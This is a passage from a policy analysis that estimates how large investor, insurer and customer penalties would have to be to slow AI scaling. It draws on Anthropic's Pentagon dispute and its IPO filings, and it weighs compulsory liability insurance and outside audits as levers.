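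Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority took key definitions from a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

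For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from what contractors build for them. The August ruling removed the wider ban, which also covered other agencies and unrelated business.

### What the Pentagon punished

The dispute reaches the third of the four steps from disclosure to delay. A large buyer read a developer's written limits and withdrew its business, but it did so because the developer was too cautious for its purposes.

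The courts disagree about what led to the penalty. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit traced it to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contract terms. The district court thought those terms alone would not have provoked the penalty, since the Pentagon had accepted them for two years and praised Claude throughout. It attributed the penalty to Anthropic's public complaints.

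Neither version is encouraging for anyone who hopes buyers will reward careful developers. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic lost a customer for keeping limits it considered necessary for safety. If the district court is right, Anthropic might have kept both the customer and the limits by saying less about the limits, which gives other developers a reason to be less open. Anthropic had also agreed, under ordinary commercial pressure and before any penalty, to drop most of the other restrictions in its policy.

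This does not test SB 53, though, because the Pentagon learned of the limits from its own contracts and negotiations, not from a safety framework. Neither limit is the sort of threshold for dangerous capabilities that a framework must contain. Armies also want things from AI, such as autonomous weapons, that pension offices and most private customers will never ask for.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

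Direct sales to government were a small part of Anthropic's business. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of annual revenue. The ban may have lowered that share. But the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic took in that much revenue in about 13 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

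The Pentagon carried out its threat. By June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune.

The damage among other customers is harder to measure. One partner with a multi-million-dollar yearly contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the district court that their members had seen contracts cancelled and partnerships frozen. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers, advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work might well do so, because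 proving that the two are separate could cost more than switching.

Anthropic told the district court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had a reason to estimate high because it was asking the court for protection. The court blocked the full measures after less than four weeks, and nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost.

In its prospectus, Anthropic mentioned delayed purchases and demands for stronger contracts. It also warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, Nolan reports. A hospital group that wanted more protection might insist on the right to end its contract without penalty if a new government order made Claude unusable. Such a clause would cost Anthropic nothing unless the order came, but it would make the company's future revenue less certain and therefore harder to borrow against.

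### Fundraising and training after the ban

Three months after the ban, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Some observers had at first expected worse, as the title of Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) suggests. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, and its November listing raised more money. Investors might have paid more without the dispute, but the company was plainly not short of capital.

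There is no sign that the penalty slowed training either. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists Anthropic's computing contracts, including one that pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can cancel that contract on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could easily have cut its spending on computing power if the lost contracts had hurt. When it delayed pretraining, it gave security and alignment as the reasons.

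The Pentagon also kept its spending within the AI industry. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and by June the Pentagon was promising its forces a range of AI suppliers.

The government soon returned to Anthropic. In April the company offered its Mythos model for defending computer systems. Amodei was soon discussing it with senior White House officials, and the district court cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Officials may still want a good enough model from a supplier they consider untrustworthy, so a developer that fears a ban has a commercial reason to train stronger models sooner.

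## How large the costs would have to be to slow scaling

No investor, insurer or customer is known to have slowed a training run by giving a developer worse terms, but harsher terms might do so. Anthropic's stock market filings allow a rough estimate of how harsh the terms would have to be, because the company had to tell investors what it earned, held and had promised to spend.

### What Anthropic holds and what it owes

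Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

The November listing brought in more than the $81.3 billion first reported, because the banks used an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) reports that its own part of the enlarged listing was $91.6 billion. Seven technology companies paid another $26.0 billion for shares in a private sale at the same price. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. It therefore has about $249 billion, not counting anything it has earned or spent since September.

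Published totals for its spending commitments range from $265.6 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they include different things.

| Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | 30 June | Fixed or minimum purchases |
| $321.4 billion | 30 June | Leases signed but not yet started |
| About $245 billion | After 30 June | Minimum payments under new or amended agreements |
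| About $314 billion | 30 September | Purchases only |
| $895.4 billion | 30 September, as filed on 2 November | Purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | As filed on 10 November | Purchases and leases |

The first prospectus left the combined total blank. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, warns that the prospectus's separate measures overlap, so readers can't just add them. The first three rows of the table add up to $832 billion. Press totals of $750 billion and Mowshowitz's "roughly $800b" probably combine the same amounts with different allowances for overlap. The $265.6 billion figure is real but leaves out the leases and everything Anthropic signed after June. The closest later figure is the $314 billion of purchase commitments that Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow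 ahead of IPO*, gives for the third quarter. Even the $900.9 billion may understate Anthropic's plans, since the company's table of obligations leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google computing power for 2028 to 2031.

The payment dates for Anthropic's compute commitments matter more than the $900.9 billion total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

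### A lower share price

If Anthropic's safety disclosures had worried investors enough to lower the listing price by 10%, and the company had sold the same number of shares, the listing would have raised $8.1 billion less than the $81.3 billion first reported. That shortfall equals 3% of the purchase commitments at 30 June and 0.9% of the full $900.9 billion.

The loss is larger when calculated from the final figures. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion before fees from its own public and private share sales, so a 10% discount would have cost it $11.8 billion, enough to pay for two months of the commitments due in the first year. Anthropic could have made up the difference by selling 11% more shares. These would have been less than 1% of the company at the valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion that The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) mentions.

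A listing that failed completely would not have stopped training at once either. In September, Anthropic's money and its $14.8 billion of undrawn credit together came to about twice what it owed over the following year. The shortage would have come later, and the company would probably then have ordered less computing power for 2028 and beyond.

### A billion-dollar premium

Suppose insurers read a worrying incident report and charge Anthropic $1 billion a year for liability cover. The premium alone would be more than three times the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. It would equal about 1.5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, and the company could pay for it by cutting its spending on computing power by 2.5%.

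The premium is larger relative to profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions, was $2.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion premium would use up a tenth of a year's income, and a premium of about $10 billion would use up all of it.

How the insurer sets the premium may matter more than how large it is. If Anthropic has to pay $1 billion whatever it does, the premium makes the company poorer but gives it no reason not to train its next model. If the insurer instead added $1 billion for each more capable model, scaling itself would cost more. To do that, the insurer would need to measure how much riskier each model was, and safety frameworks do not provide a measure that works across developers.

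### Lost customers

Business customers could withdraw much more money than insurers could. How much revenue would Anthropic have to lose before it could no longer meet its commitments?

Anthropic could lose all its customer revenue in the first year and still have about $160 billion left. Its costs other than computing were about $4.6 billion in the third quarter, on the same adjusted basis. A year at that rate, plus the $70.7 billion of commitments, comes to about $89 billion.

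The period to the end of 2030 gives a very different answer. Assume that Anthropic raises no more money, buys no computing power beyond its commitments, cancels none of them and keeps its other costs at the present level. Over 17 quarters those other costs come to $78.2 billion. Then:

revenue needed = commitments + other costs − money in hand

revenue needed = 451.6 + 78.2 − 248.9 = $280.9 billion

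This is about $16.5 billion a quarter, slightly less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

| Average quarterly revenue before any loss | Share that could go |
|---|---|
| $17.0 billion (no growth) | 3% |
| $33.9 billion (double) | 51% |
| $50.9 billion (triple) | 68% |

If Anthropic stopped growing today, permanently losing 3% of its revenue would leave it short of money by the end of 2030. If its revenue instead averaged twice today's level, it could lose half its customers without running short. A boycott would therefore matter mainly by slowing growth. Customers who stayed but didn't expand their use could put more strain on Anthropic than a few who left publicly.

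The strain would also take years to appear. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If all five left tomorrow and nothing else grew, the company would run out of money in early 2030, assuming it pays the commitments due after the first year in equal quarterly amounts. Its managers would see the shortage coming and act sooner, and lenders would probably notice before that. But the calculation leaves out new borrowing and share sales, which Anthropic has so far found easy.

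### What speed is worth

A developer will accept a market penalty if avoiding it costs more, and delaying a release for safety can be expensive. Anthropic earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, about $13.6 billion, from models it had released in the previous six months.

Delaying those models would not have lost the whole amount, since many customers would have kept using the old ones. Suppose 25% of that revenue, or $3.4 billion per quarter, depends on offering the newest model. A six-week delay would then cost about $1.6 billion, which is more than an insurer could offset by waiving an entire $1 billion premium in return for the delay.

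Investors might have imposed a large enough penalty. A delay that saved the company from a 10% discount at its listing would have been worth $11.8 billion, which on the same assumptions would have paid for about ten months of waiting. Of the three penalties, a discount on a very large share sale could most clearly outweigh the reward for speed, but investors can impose it only when the developer is raising money. They would also have to prefer the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced one, but the rise had too many other possible causes to show that investors favored the delay.

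The one-quarter share is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only a tenth of the revenue from new models depended on speed, the six-week delay would cost about $630 million and the $1 billion premium would be enough. Anthropic warned investors that delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relations, EconoTimes reports. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do much of the work of improving AI.

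### Bills for idle chips

Large fixed bills may make a developer harder to discipline, even though they give it more reason to avoid upsetting anyone. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon, and it must pay the difference if it uses less than the minimum. Some of its data centre and power contracts last 20 years, require payment for computing power whether or not it is used, and pass on fuel costs without a cap.

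If Anthropic has already committed $100 for computing time and a worried customer cancels the work that would have filled it, selling the time to someone else for $60 is better than leaving the chips idle. The company therefore has a reason to cut prices, launch another product or release a model sooner. A developer that could return the chips would have less need to do any of these. A developer in desperate financial trouble might also cut spending on safety testing before it gave up a product that brought in money.

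At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that buying too little capacity could send customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave Anthropic without the revenue to pay for it. The company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. This makes a moderate loss of customers less likely to cause a crisis. But buying too little is also expensive, as with the $5 billion of short-notice computing in the third quarter.

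Anthropic has some room to slow down. Its strategy is to secure data centres early and leave the larger spending on chips until later, and it normally buys computing power 12 to 18 months before it needs it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. If investors or customers turned against the company this winter, the effect would probably appear in its chip orders for 2028, long after the model that prompted the reaction went on sale.

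Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers and would rather it didn't cut its orders. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft all bought shares in the private sale, and all supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner notes that Broadcom sells Anthropic equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. These companies gain as both suppliers and shareholders if Anthropic scales, so they might well step in if other investors demanded a discount on safety grounds. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts set conditions on when Anthropic can draw some of its financing. There is no public sign that any supplier has used those conditions to influence how Anthropic trains its models.

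### Rivals with other income

Google can pay for its models out of advertising revenue. Its parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so a $1 billion premium would have been less than 0.3% of revenue, compared with 1.5% for Anthropic. Meta is in a similar position, and xAI can draw on SpaceX's other businesses. Shareholders who dislike Google's safety framework can't sell their stake in its AI business without also selling their stake in its search engine.

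Alphabet and Meta have both begun raising money on public markets to pay for AI, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, so their investors may gain some influence. But the same penalty would hurt Anthropic more than Google, and customers might move from one to the other. Google also owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it would recover a little of any business it lost to Anthropic.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own, because the company thinks most of the necessary steps have to apply to the whole industry. That position is convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, but the arithmetic gives it some support. No developer would have to slow down alone if a penalty fell on all of them at once, and that normally takes a law.

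### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear example

A government could forbid developers to train or release a model above some threshold unless they had liability insurance. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would probably matter more than the premium, because a developer that couldn't buy cover would have to wait. This would give insurers a power over scaling that they lack today, which they could use to demand tests or documents.

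Supporters of the idea often point to nuclear power. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers offered reactor operators no more than $60 million of cover and companies were unwilling to build without protection against larger claims. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

Congress later replaced most of the government's promise with money from the industry. The operator of a large reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

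The second layer gives each nuclear operator a reason to worry about the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and rate one another's plants. It keeps the ratings confidential, but the industry's mutual property insurer considers them when setting premiums. An AI version could require ten large developers to promise $10 billion each towards any catastrophe one of them caused. Anthropic's $10 billion would be about 4% of the money it has now, so the promise alone would not slow it much, but it might make Anthropic care a good deal more about xAI's safeguards.

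Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to get nuclear reactors built, and its cap on liability made them cheaper to build. An AI developer with $10 billion of compulsory cover and no liability above that amount could scale with less financial risk than it faces now. A law meant to slow AI developers would have to require the insurance without capping their liability.

### Why insurance needs liability

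Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment on a report to California's government that suggested insurance could make AI companies bear the costs they impose on society. They object that insurance does little by itself, because a company that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has no reason to buy insurance.

They argue that compulsory insurance would not solve this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm to strangers, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. If gaps in the law mean that a court would make the developer pay in only one case in ten, the insurer's expected cost is $5 million. It would base its premium on the smaller figure, and the developer would have a tenth of the proper incentive to be careful. Weak enforcement would have the same effect, and so would a federal law that overrode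 state liability rules.

In a severe nuclear accident, American reactor operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Their insurance therefore covers a fairly clear duty to pay. Someone harmed by an AI system, by contrast, would usually have to show that the developer was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the harm.

Weil and Arnold are equally doubtful that disclosure can do the job alone. They point out that the science of climate change has been reasonably clear for decades, but it hasn't given oil companies enough reason to change. They think a carbon price would supply that incentive, and that liability is the closest equivalent for AI because nobody can measure a model's risk well enough to tax it in advance. They still see disclosure as useful because better information helps companies decide by contract who should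 bear a loss, and it helps courts after an accident.

The main gap in California's approach seems to be that SB 53 informs the public about dangers without making the developer pay for them. Weil and Arnold are probably too optimistic that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to a particular system. A criminal might use three models and a stolen account to attack a hospital, and the hospital might never learn which model found the weakness.

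### Objections and replies

Compulsory insurance might not cover the worst losses, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. Partial cover could still give an insurer a reason to inspect the developer. But the insurer would inspect mainly for accidents up to its policy limit, and with $249 billion Anthropic could pay for most of those itself. A mandate would do more for the victims of smaller developers. It would also protect Anthropic's victims if the company failed, because they would otherwise have to compete with its landlords and chip suppliers for the same money.

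Weil has proposed that courts charge for risks too large to insure by adding punitive damages after a smaller accident, to reflect the catastrophe that the same carelessness might have caused. If the carelessness had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm was $1 billion. If it also had a 1% chance of causing the smaller accident, the court would have to charge $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion, each time the smaller accident happened.

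A developer that expected such a judgment would have a strong reason to slow down. But an American court would be very unlikely to impose one under current law. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to less than $1 billion for an accident that did $100 million of damage. The court would also have to accept the one-in-10,000 estimate.

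A lack of data need not stop insurers from covering AI developers. In 1957 they had almost no record of reactor accidents and still sold cover, with low limits and the government insuring the next layer of losses. A government could also give insurers the confidential AI incident reports it already receives. But this data would go out of date much faster than reactor data, because a developer may replace its model within six months, while reactors of one design run for decades.

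Insurers also tend to react to losses, as they did with ransomware. The nuclear operators likewise set up their inspectors after an accident, several years after the pooled second layer of cover was created. A mandate would improve on this by making somebody examine a developer's safeguards before its first large claim. But it would not specify what the insurer should look for, and an insurer competing on price might settle for a questionnaire.

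### The auditors due by 31 December

Insurers and investors may soon be able to rely on outside audits of AI companies rather than inspect the companies themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards are available.

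The announced deadlines cover hiring the auditors and setting the standards, but not publishing the findings. Investors and insurers have no announced right to see the findings, so their access will probably depend on existing rules and on bargaining. A listed company might have to disclose a finding serious enough to matter to shareholders. An insurer could require the full report before providing directors' and officers' cover, and a bank could ask for it under a confidentiality agreement, as banks already do with SOC 2 reports.

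AI audits could come to serve investors and insurers as financial audits serve lenders. Lenders routinely require audited accounts, and if an auditor refuses to approve them, lenders can act on that refusal without understanding every entry. If AI auditors gave a similar opinion against a common standard, investors and insurers would have a judgement that they could compare between developers and write into a contract, which safety frameworks don't give them. A loan agreement could then bar a developer from drawing more money while its auditor's objections remained open. This would directly restrict funding for the next training run, and the lender would not have to put a price on catastrophe.
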